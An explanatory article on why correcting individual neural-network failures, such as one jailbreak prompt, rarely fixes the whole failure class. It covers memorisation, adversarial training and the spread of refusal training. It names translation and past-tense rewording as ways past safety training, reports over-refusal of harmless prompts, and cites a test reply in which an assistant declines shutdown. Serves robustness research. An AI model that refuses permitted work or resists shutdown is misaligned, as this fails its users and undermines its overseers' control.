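# Why training a neural network on individual failures does not make it robust to the whole class

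## What it means to fix one failure or a whole class of failures

When a neural network gives a wrong or unwanted output, its developers can train it on that input together with the right answer. The network then nearly always handles that input, but it often still fails on other inputs for the same reason. In that case, the training has fixed one failure but not the whole class it belongs to. This happens in image classifiers, programs that play the board game Go, and the language models behind chat assistants.

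A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes a numerical input, such as the pixels of a picture or the encoded words of a question, and passes it through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a label or the next word of a reply. Training sets the weights using examples, each of which pairs an input with a desired output, and a loss function, which is large when the network's output is far from the desired one and near zero when the two agree. The standard procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure uses only the training examples. Networks often handle new inputs well, but only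 because weights that suit the training examples tend to suit similar inputs too.

### A failure and its class

Suppose a company wants its chat model to refuse harmful requests. A user types "Write a message that tricks my grandmother into giving me her bank password", and the model writes the message. The company adds this prompt to the training data, with a refusal as the desired output, and runs gradient descent until the model refuses.

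The grandmother prompt is a *failure sample*, one input on which the network gives a wrong or unwanted output. The *failure class* consists of all inputs on which the network fails for the same underlying reason, most of which nobody has observed. Suppose the reason is that the model does not recognise a request for help with fraud when the victim is a relative. Then the class also contains the request with an uncle in place of the grandmother, the request in Portuguese, and a question about how grandsons used to obtain such passwords. These other members of the class are *variants* of the original prompt. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) list translation and the past tense among the simple tricks that still get past models after safety training. They attribute this to prompts that are natural language but lie just outside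 what the model saw in training. Inputs unlike the training data are usually called *out of distribution*.

After a *narrow fix*, the network handles the failure samples it was trained on but not other members of their class. After a *class-wide fix*, it also handles members it was not trained on. Some fixes fall between the two. For example, a model may learn to refuse a harmful question in Portuguese but still answer it when it is phrased in the past tense. A fix must also preserve ordinary behaviour to be useful. A model that refuses every message about grandmothers handles every failure that involves them, but it also refuses harmless requests, such as help planning a grandmother's birthday party.

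People define the class by a reason or a rule, but the network receives only a string of words and a refusal. It could bring its loss on that example down to nearly zero by refusing this exact string, by refusing any prompt that mentions both a grandmother and a password, or by refusing any request for help in cheating someone out of money. The example fits all three rules, though the company had only the last in mind. Further examples rule out some of the unintended rules, but never all of them.

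People have to judge why the model failed, and the same failure can belong to several classes. If the model answered because it misses fraud within families, the class is fraud involving relatives. If it answered because it treats any request for "a message" as harmless office work, the class also includes threats and blackmail, and the uncle example is a poor test of it. Research on images avoids this difficulty by defining the class with a formula, such as every picture that differs from a given photograph by less than a set amount in each pixel. No such formula exists for prompts that ask for the same thing. Hu and colleagues therefore define the class by the output, grouping all prompts likely to draw a harmful reply, whatever their wording.

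### Memorisation

The extreme case of a narrow fix is an answer that the network has merely memorised. Researchers use the word loosely. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions, and many papers that use "memorisation" as a synonym for learning or fitting. Here it means getting a training example right only because that example was in the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a score. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ the training set and $(x_i, y_i)$ its $i$-th example, an input with its desired output. Then

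$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the probability that a network $h$ gets example $i$ right after training on the full set. The second is the same probability after training on the set without example $i$. Both are probabilities because training involves chance, such as the random weights it starts from.

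Suppose the company trains 1,000 copies of its model, each on a random 70% of the data, so that 700 copies train on the grandmother prompt and 300 do not. Of the 700, 686 (98%) refuse the prompt, compared with only 24 (8%) of the 300. The score is 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90. Feldman suggests calling an answer memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5, so this refusal counts as memorised. If 285 of the 300 had refused, the score would have been 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, which would mean that the rest of the data already taught the refusal.

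Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made the score practical to measure by comparing random subsets in this way, because removing each example in turn from a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. With 2,000 runs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they estimated that about 32% of the training examples score 0.3 or more. These examples were a mix of unusual pictures and mislabelled ones.

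A corrected failure will almost always score high, because the model failed on the prompt when it had trained without it, so the second term is near zero. A high score therefore does not by itself show that the fix is narrow. Checking that requires what Feldman and Zhang call influence, which is the same difference between training with and without example $i$, but measured on another example $j$. The fix is narrow if adding the grandmother prompt raises the chance of refusing that prompt alone, and it has spread if the chance of refusing the uncle prompt rises too. Memorised examples can help related ones. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a single memorised training picture clearly raised accuracy on a test picture of the same category.

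*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score measures whether a network can classify an example without having seen it, which depends on generalisation from the rest of the training set rather than on memorisation. That is a fair description, but the score is still useful for judging a fix, because we want to know whether the network can learn the right answer from the rest of the data.

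### Adversarial training and robust risk

The company in the example waited for a user to find the failure. *Adversarial training* instead searches for inputs on which the current network fails and trains on them. The idea comes from image classification, where Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible change to a picture, chosen to maximise the network's error, could make the network misclassify it. They named such pictures adversarial examples and mixed a constantly renewed pool of them into the training of a small network that reads handwritten digits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then computed the change in a single fast step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which made the training practical, and cut their digit network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and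 colleagues put attack and defence into one formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Adversarial training is still the most effective defence in practice, according to Lee and Chung's *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

The formula is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

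Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $D$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$. An attacker may change the input by any $\delta$ in the set $\Delta$, for instance any change that moves no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

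In practice, the search and the training alternate. For each example in a batch, the procedure starts from a random permitted change and adjusts it in small steps that increase the loss, moving it back into $\Delta$ whenever it leaves. It then updates the weights with one step of gradient descent on the altered inputs. The search starts again after each update, because the weights have changed and the old worst case may no longer be the worst. For chat models, Hu and colleagues search over changes to the embeddings, the numerical codes that represent the words of a prompt.

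The set $\Delta$ can be a poor approximation of the failure class. A Portuguese translation of the grandmother prompt is not a small change to the English original, so a model could resist every change in $\Delta$ and still answer the translation. More generally, Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may depend on assumptions about the attacker that natural shifts in the data need not satisfy.

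There is a second difficulty, which remains even when $\Delta$ is well chosen. The expectation in the formula runs over every input the network might meet, and developers have only $N$ training examples. So they minimise the *robust risk on the training set*,

$$R_{\text{train}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i),$$

and hope to lower the *robust risk on the population*,

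$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R_{\text{train}}$ is the share of training examples for which some permitted change makes the network answer wrongly, and $R_{\text{pop}}$ is the probability that such a change exists for a newly drawn example.

The training figure can reach zero while the population figure stays high, because the training figure constrains the network only near $N$ points. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) constructs a classifier for which this happens. Within the permitted distance of a training example, it returns that example's label. Everywhere else it behaves like an ordinary classifier, accurate on unaltered inputs and easy to fool. No permitted change to a training example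 causes an error, so $R_{\text{train}}$ is zero. A new input will typically lie outside all the protected regions, where a small change fools the classifier. The equivalent for a chat model is to attach a list of known bad prompts, with near-identical wordings of each, to an otherwise unchanged model. The construction proves that such a classifier exists, but not that gradient descent finds something like it.

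Even a training procedure that does not tend to memorise may have too little data to produce a robust network. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of points, each a bell-shaped cloud in $d$ dimensions, arranged so that a single example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. To classify them robustly, against changes of a fixed size in every coordinate, any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so robust classification would take about 55 times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, though the clouds are far simpler than photographs. For another artificial distribution, with values of only +1 and −1, the paper shows that a simple thresholding step removes the need for extra examples,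 so the number needed for robustness depends on how the data are distributed.

During a single training run, robustness on the training examples sometimes keeps rising while robustness on new examples falls, which is called *robust overfitting*. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found it on all four image datasets they tried. This gap in robustness seems to be largest for rare examples. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, used Feldman's score to identify rare examples. They found that networks could fit most of these even under attack, but accuracy under attack on similar test images stayed at about 10%.

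### Three levels at which a fix can hold

The least demanding level is fixing the trained sample, which means the chat model now refuses the exact grandmother prompt it was trained on. Gradient descent optimizes for this directly, so success is almost automatic and is little evidence of a broader fix.

At the level of unseen variants, the model refuses rewordings it was not trained on, such as the Portuguese version or the one about the uncle. A class-wide fix has to work at this level. The result is less convincing if the company's own staff wrote the variants in an afternoon, because those variants will probably resemble the training prompts more than the class as a whole does.

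The most demanding level is a *fresh attack*, a new search for failures that someone runs against the network after the fix. Researchers usually report the outcome as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted output. A fix can do well on unseen variants and still do badly against a fresh attack. Suppose the model refuses 95% of new rewordings. An attacker who tries 100 of them, each with an independent 5% chance of success, gets at least one harmful reply with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. An attacker who uses each reply to choose the next wording will probably need fewer tries. Surviving a fresh attack doesn't prove that the fix covers the whole class, because the search may have been weak. Rice and colleagues list several defences for image classifiers that seemed to work until stronger attacks defeated them.

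## How far the correction of one example reaches

Training a network on one input also changes its output on other inputs, because they all pass through the same weights. A short calculation gives the size of this change for a single step of gradient descent, and shows how one correction can fix some variants of a failure, miss others, and make a previously correct answer wrong.

### One gradient step, two inputs

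Let $f(x,w)$ be the network's output for input $x$ and weights $w$, and let the output be a single number. The network gets $x$ wrong, so its developers take one step of gradient descent on $x$ with the desired output $y$. The new weights are

$$w^{+}=w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,\nabla_w f(x,w).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_w f(x,w)$ has one entry per weight, measuring how strongly the output at $x$ responds to a small increase in that weight. Weights with a stronger effect on the output at $x$ therefore change more.

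Now take another input $x'$, which played no part in the step. Its output shifts because the weights have moved. If the step is small, the shift is roughly the sum, over all weights, of how far each weight moved times how strongly the output at $x'$ responds to it:

$$f(x',w^{+})-f(x',w)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,K(x',x),\qquad K(x',x)=\big\langle \nabla_w f(x',w),\,\nabla_w f(x,w)\big\rangle.$$

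When the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the factor $-\partial L/\partial f$ equals $y-f(x,w)$, the error at $x$. The output at $x'$ then changes by the learning rate times the error at $x$ times $K(x',x)$. He and Su (2019) derive this in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*. The derivation omits terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, which are small for one small step but can add up over a long training run.

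The inner product $K$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the products. It is large and positive when the same weight changes raise both outputs, near zero when the outputs depend on different weights, and negative when weight changes that raise one output lower the other. For an actual network, $K$ is called the *empirical* neural tangent kernel. The name "neural tangent kernel" comes from a 2018 paper by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler and strictly refers to the limit of an infinitely wide network with random weights.

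$K$ in effect measures how similar two inputs are to the network, and it reflects their meaning only where meaning has shaped the weights. Two prompts that ask for the same thing can therefore have a low $K$ if the network processes them through different weights, while a harmful prompt and a harmless one can have a high $K$ because they share most of their words.

### A worked example

Suppose the company's chat model computes a score for each prompt and refuses when the score is above 0. To keep the arithmetic exact, let the score be a weighted sum of the prompt's features, and let every prompt's feature vector have length 1. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is then the feature vector, and $K$ is the cosine of the angle between two prompts' feature vectors, which is 1 for a prompt compared with itself. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 1.

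The grandmother prompt scores −1 and should score +1, so the error is 2. One step raises its score by 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, to +1, and the model now refuses. Three other prompts also start at −1, and the same step changes each of their scores by twice the prompt's similarity to the grandmother prompt.

| Prompt | Similarity to the trained prompt | Score before | Score after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
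| The grandmother prompt | 1 | −1 | +1 | Refused, correctly |
| The same request about an uncle | 0.9 | −1 | +0.8 | Refused, correctly |
| "How do I help my grandmother reset her bank password?" | 0.6 | −1 | +0.2 | Refused, wrongly |
| How grandsons used to obtain such passwords | 0.4 | −1 | −0.2 | Answered, wrongly |

After the step, the model still answers the question in the past tense, and it now refuses a harmless request for help with a reset. A person would judge the past-tense question to be closer to the original than the reset request is, but the correction spreads according to similarity in the model's features, where the reset request is closer.

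No amount of training on the grandmother prompt alone gets all four prompts right, because a harmless prompt ranks between two harmful ones in similarity to it. Every training step moves the weights along the same direction, so any other prompt's score rises by the grandmother prompt's rise times the similarity between the two. The model starts refusing the harmless request once the grandmother prompt has risen by about 1.67, but it doesn't refuse the past-tense question until the rise passes 2.5. If the company stops early, when the grandmother prompt has reached +0.5, the model correctly refuses the uncle prompt (+0.35) and answers the harmless request (−0.1), but it still answers the past-tense question (−0.4).

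The company could add more examples, such as the harmless request with its proper answer, or try to change the features to alter the ranking. The features are fixed in this toy model, but in a real network they depend on the weights, so $K$ can change during training.

### Local elasticity

He and Su set out to measure how the effect of a step fades as inputs become less alike. They call a network *locally elastic* if a step on $x$ changes the output at similar inputs a good deal, and changes it gradually less as the inputs become more dissimilar. Their main measure compares $c(x')$, the change that a step on $x$ causes in the output at $x'$, with $c(x)$, the change that it causes at $x$ itself:

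$$S_{\text{rel}}(x,x')=\frac{|c(x')|}{|c(x)|}.$$

In the worked example this ratio is just the similarity, 0.9, 0.6 or 0.4.

He and Su first experimented on artificial data in which distance has a clear meaning. One dataset consisted of two closed curves winding around each other, and the other of two box-like walls, one inside the other. A network had to tell the two curves, or the two walls, apart. During training, He and Su recorded $S_{\text{rel}}$ for pairs of points on the same curve or wall, and the shortest distance between the points along that curve or wall. They then repeated the experiments with a linear network of the same size, which lacks the nonlinear function that neurons normally apply to their input.

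In the ordinary networks, influence fell steadily with distance, with a correlation of −0.97 for the curves and −0.92 for the walls. In the linear networks it did not fall steadily, and the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14. On the curves, the average ratio was 0.44 for the ordinary network and 0.68 for the linear one, so a step in the linear network disturbed the other points more.

He and Su explain the difference with a network that has one hidden layer and random starting weights. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A step on $x$ changes only the weights of neurons that are active at $x$, and these weights affect $x'$ only through neurons that are active there as well. The ratio of the two changes (with its sign) is therefore approximately

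$$\frac{x^{\top}x'+1}{\|x\|^{2}+1}\;\times\;(\text{share of the neurons active at }x\text{ that are also active at }x').$$

For the linear network, only the first factor remains. Take an input $x$ with $\|x\|^2=9$ and its mirror image $x'=-x$, which is about as different from $x$ as an input of that length can be. The first factor is (−9 + 1)/(9 + 1) = −0.8, so correcting the linear network at $x$ changes its output at $x'$ by 80% as much, in the opposite direction. In the ReLU network with random weights, about a fifth of the neurons active at $x$ are also active at $x'$, so the output at $x'$ changes by only about 16% as much as at $x$.

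These artificial datasets have a built-in measure of distance between examples, which photographs and prompts lack. He and Su tested real images and found that a network's similarity can match human categories only loosely. They took pairs of handwritten digits that are hard to separate, such as 5 and 9, and trained a network to tell both from other digits but not from each other. They then grouped the images by how strongly a training step on one changed the output on another. With a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the groups matched the true digits for 97.6% of images for 5 and 9, 91.3% for 7 and 9, and 64.1% for 5 and 8. Grouping by raw pixels matched between 50% and 77% on the six pairs. On small colour photographs, using simpler two-layer networks, the same method separated pairs such as cats and birds, or cars and horses, with 50% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would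 give 50%. Networks already trained on the task gave better groups than networks with random weights, which suggests that part of the similarity is learned.

Su (2021) suggests in *Neurashed* how this similarity might arise. He models a network as a hierarchy of features, in which an input activates a path from simple features up to a category. A training step on a picture of a leopard strengthens the features along its path. A tiger shares many of those features and a brown bear fewer, so the step changes the output more for the tiger. The model is deliberately simplified and Su calls his account preliminary, but it fits the worked example well, because the uncle prompt shares nearly all the features that the correction strengthens and the past-tense question shares few.

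How far a correction reaches also depends on when in training it happens. Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, followed the ratio through training. They found that He and Su's version did not separate categories clearly in networks that output a probability for each category, so they replaced it with one that compares how much the whole set of predicted probabilities shifts at each input, averaged over 20 pictures per category. On photographs of house numbers and of objects, a step on one picture affected pictures of its own category more than pictures of others. The influence within a category stayed roughly constant during training, while the influence on other categories kept falling. So correcting a picture late in training can still affect others of its category, but it affects other categories less than it would have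 earlier.

That pattern may not hold for other tasks. Dan and colleagues trained a network to predict the sum of the absolute values of 50 inputs. The ratio rose quickly while the error was dropping and then stayed high, so steps late in training reached further, relative to their effect on the trained input, than steps at the start.

### What a memorised picture helps

A full training run takes many thousands of steps on many examples, and the effects of those steps could cancel out or build up. Feldman and Zhang's influence score measures the end result by comparing networks trained with and without a given example. They searched for pairs in which a training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the probability of a correct answer on a test picture of the same category by at least 0.15.

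In ImageNet, the pairs of training and test pictures included 1,462 test pictures, about 3% of the test set. For 1,298 of these, only one training picture had an effect that large. When the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the influences were lower, and the pictures in those pairs usually came from different series but still looked very much alike.

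To check whether memorised pictures also helped in ways that the search had missed, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training pictures in such pairs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and trained the network again. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the whole test set dropped from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it dropped from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those 888 pictures account for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall, so almost all the benefit of the removed pictures had gone to their look-alikes.

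A network usually memorises a corrected input. When it does, the evidence from photographs suggests that the correction will also help with near-copies, but probably not with variants that fail for the same reason and look different. Those variants are more like the other test pictures, which gained almost nothing. The analogy is imperfect, because the memorised photographs were ordinary training data and had not been chosen because a finished network failed on them.

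As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This gave 38 training pictures with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network each time. The fixed features had already placed the memorised pictures close to others of their category, so the last layer had little left to memorise. During a long run, then, a network fits unusual examples largely by changing its features. This also changes $K$, which makes the one-step calculation unreliable.

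### Corrections in language models

A language model's output is a probability for every possible answer, and these probabilities must add up to 1. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis based partly on joint work with Danica Sutherland, extends the one-step calculation to this case. For a classifier, the change in the log-probabilities at $x'$ after a step on $x$ is approximately

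$$\Delta\log p(x')\;\approx\;-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the predicted probabilities at $x$ and the desired answer, and replaces the error in the earlier formula. $\mathcal{K}$ is the neural tangent kernel, which is now a matrix because there are several outputs. $\mathcal{A}$ is a correction that keeps the probabilities at $x'$ adding up to 1. In a network that reads handwritten digits, a training step on a picture of a 4 makes the label "4" more likely for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, and barely affects a picture of a 0. Ren found that the size of $\mathcal{K}$ changed a lot during training, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable after the first few dozen passes through the data.

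The gap $\mathcal{G}$ shrinks as the network learns an example, which affects how it learns examples whose labels disagree with their neighbours. Ren trained a small network on artificial data and tracked its predictions on individual examples. When an example's label was wrong or untypical, the prediction first moved towards the answer that similar examples supported, and only later towards the example's own label. Similar examples pull on the prediction early on, but their pull weakens as the network fits them, while the example's own gap stays large. A corrected failure may go through the same two stages if the rest of the training data supports the old answer.

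Ren then followed real language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters while they trained on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer. For 500 of those prompts, he tracked the probability of the trained answer and of several other kinds of answer. The trained answer became steadily more likely, while ungrammatical strings became steadily less likely. Rewordings of the trained answer first became more likely and then less. Ren's explanation is that rewordings gain probability because they resemble the trained answer, but also lose probability to it because the total is fixed. Once the model is confident in the trained answer, the gap between its prediction and the training target is small, so the gain shrinks and the loss dominates.

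These rewordings change the answer, not the prompt, so they are not variants in the sense used here. They do show that more training on the same example can narrow what a model learns. After brief training on a refusal, a model may become more likely to refuse in many different ways, but with longer training it may come to favor the exact sentence in the data.

Ren also measured how likely the model was to answer each prompt with the preferred answer to a different training prompt. The training data never paired the two, but these mismatched answers became more likely throughout training, though more slowly than the correct ones. He suggests this may be one reason fine-tuning makes models invent facts, since a phrase that was right for one question becomes more likely in answers to another. Refusals could spread to unrelated prompts in the same way, because a refusal fits very many prompts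 and appears repeatedly in safety training.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how refusal training spreads to harmless prompts. They trained three language models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then handled more than 90% of harmful test prompts safely. But all three refused more than 20% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% in the first half of training.

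To find out why, Lu and colleagues estimated the kernel between prompts, using only the first word or word fragment of the answer because it largely determines whether the model goes on to refuse. The kernel between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high before training and stayed high throughout. Standard refusal training barely changed the model's ranking of similar prompts, so each step on a harmful prompt also pushed the look-alikes towards a refusal. The same thing happened to the harmless request at similarity 0.6 in the worked example.

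Lu and colleagues also intervened on the similarity, because its correlation with wrong refusals would be weak evidence on its own. Before the refusal training, which they left unchanged, they added a stage that pushed the model's internal features for harmful prompts away from those for harmless look-alikes, with all later layers frozen. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this lowers an upper bound on the kernel, and they measured a clear drop in the kernel itself. For comparison, they tried the more obvious remedy of adding the harmless look-alikes, with proper answers, to the refusal training.

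The table shows the share of prompts that each model answered on OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that none of the methods used in training.

| Model | Refusal training only | With harmless look-alikes added | With the features separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | 59% | 59% | 85% |

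Adding the look-alikes helped one of the three models on this test, while separating the features helped all three. Safety on harmful prompts stayed within two percentage points for the larger models and rose from 72% to 81% for the smallest. These results are good evidence that similarity inside the network determines which other examples a correction affects, although the extra stage also had other effects, such as lowering LLaMA-3's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%. Lu and colleagues tested only fairly small models and say that larger ones still need checking.

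### Does a correction reach further in larger models?

If larger models represent prompts more by meaning than by wording, a correction should reach more of the variants that people would group together. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, in which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how a model's output would change if a given passage were added to its training data. Their estimate compares gradients, as $K$ does, but also accounts for how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. They applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

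One of their test cases was a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down and says it wants to go on existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were mostly unrelated to it, including one about bishops in colonial America. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. The top one was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Influence between languages was also stronger in larger models, which suggests that in those models a correction in English is more likely to reach the Portuguese version of the grandmother prompt.

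A correction that spreads by meaning is not guaranteed to fix the whole class, because it can also reach harmless prompts that share a theme with harmful ones. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became much safer than the 1.5-billion-parameter version after the same kind of refusal training (95% against 72%). The larger model answered fewer of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench (34% against 72%) but more of those in OKTest (87% against 75%). It had also trained for one more pass through the data, so size may not explain the whole difference.

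Grosse and colleagues studied passages from the models' pretraining data and could search only part of it. Their method also describes only small changes around the trained weights, so it would probably miss a large reorganisation of the network. Within those limits, they found that, surprisingly, a passage had almost no influence when it contained the test sentence's key phrases in the opposite order. A correction might therefore miss a variant that only reverses the order of the key phrases in the original request, even in a model that links passages by theme.

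## Why a network can fit every failure it is shown and still fail on new ones

Correcting one failure mostly helps with inputs that the network already treats as similar, so developers usually correct many failures at once. A network can learn all of these corrections and still fail on new members of the same class, because fitting the corrections can take far fewer examples and a far smaller network than learning what the corrected failures have in common.

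### Fitting labels that follow no pattern

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training pictures. Every training picture had a random label, so there was no pattern to learn. The networks still fitted these labels perfectly, using the same training settings that worked for the true labels. On new pictures their error was 90%, the same as guessing among the ten categories.

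A network can therefore reach perfect accuracy on its training set without learning any rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result troubled theorists. The classical explanation of why a model does well on new data is that the model is too simple to fit nonsense, so if it fits the training data, it has probably found a real pattern. Neural networks can fit nonsense, yet they also do well on new pictures when the training labels are true. Whether a network learns a rule or memorizes the examples must then depend on the data and the training procedure, since its size allows both.

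A network can memorise random labels even under some forms of adversarial training, which seems to make memorising harder because the network has to give the right label for every permitted change to a picture as well as for the picture itself. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) repeated the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with two adversarial training procedures, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The standard procedure, from Mądry and colleagues, searches for the worst altered version of each picture and trains only on that. The other, TRADES, penalises wrong answers on the unaltered picture and any difference between the network's predictions on the unaltered and altered pictures. With true labels, both procedures reached almost 100% accuracy on the training pictures, even under attack. With random labels, the standard procedure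 failed to converge, but TRADES again reached almost 100%.

The networks were the same size in both cases, so the standard procedure did not fail for lack of capacity. Dong and colleagues traced the failure to unstable gradients. When the weights shift slightly, the search may find a very different worst case, which can make the gradient jump. They proved that the jump can exceed the change in the ordinary gradient by up to $2\epsilon K$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to the input and $K$ measures how fast the gradient varies with the input. TRADES mostly learns the unaltered pictures for the first 25 or so passes through the data and fits the altered ones afterwards. When Dong and colleagues changed the standard procedure to start with unaltered pictures and move gradually to altered ones, it fitted the random labels too.

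Dong and colleagues tried the usual safeguards against memorisation: data augmentation (training on shifted or flipped copies of the pictures), penalties on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. None of them much affected how well TRADES memorised random labels. If the loss under attack falls to zero on the training set, a developer can conclude that the network has enough capacity and that the procedure converged, but can't infer much about new failures.

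### Robustness that rises in training and falls in testing

With true labels, a network has a real pattern to learn, and adversarial training does teach it part of that pattern. Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. After each pass through the data, they used test pictures to measure its *robust error*, the share of pictures it misclassifies under attack. This error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the hundredth pass, when the training schedule cut the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. In ordinary training, by contrast, the test loss tends to keep improving.

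The rise in robust error differed in size across their four datasets.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a network that other researchers had released. The final figure varied by about nine points over the last few passes, so the size of that rise is uncertain, but its direction matches the other three.

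The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the training pictures, attacked the network on them throughout training, and kept the weights that did best. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the weights that did best on the test set itself. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. The published result for TRADES, 43.4%, came from weights saved early in training, and training to the end raised the error to 50.6%. The standard procedure with early stopping did about as well as TRADES.

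Rice and colleagues then looked for something better. On the smaller network, the following remedies gave these robust errors on test pictures.

| Remedy | At the end of training | At the best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out pictures | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Penalty on the squared size of weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
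| Blanking out a random square of each picture | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Blending pairs of pictures and their labels | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures, labelled by an ordinary classifier | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Only the extra pictures clearly beat early stopping, and only when combined with it, because the robust error varied widely late in training. Larger networks did better throughout but had the same gap between their best and final results.

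Early stopping reduces overfitting, but it does not make the network learn the whole class. Even with its best weights, the network in the first experiment misclassified 43% of new pictures under attack. Developers can still use early stopping to judge when the training figures are no longer reliable, if they keep some failures out of training and attack the network on those.

### Hard examples

The decline must come from something the network learns late. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, traced it to the hardest training pictures. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network misclassified them during training, then followed the hardest 10,000 and the easiest 10,000 separately. When the learning rate dropped, the network's accuracy under attack began to rise on the hard pictures and fall on test pictures,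 but did not change on the easy ones. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly at that point.

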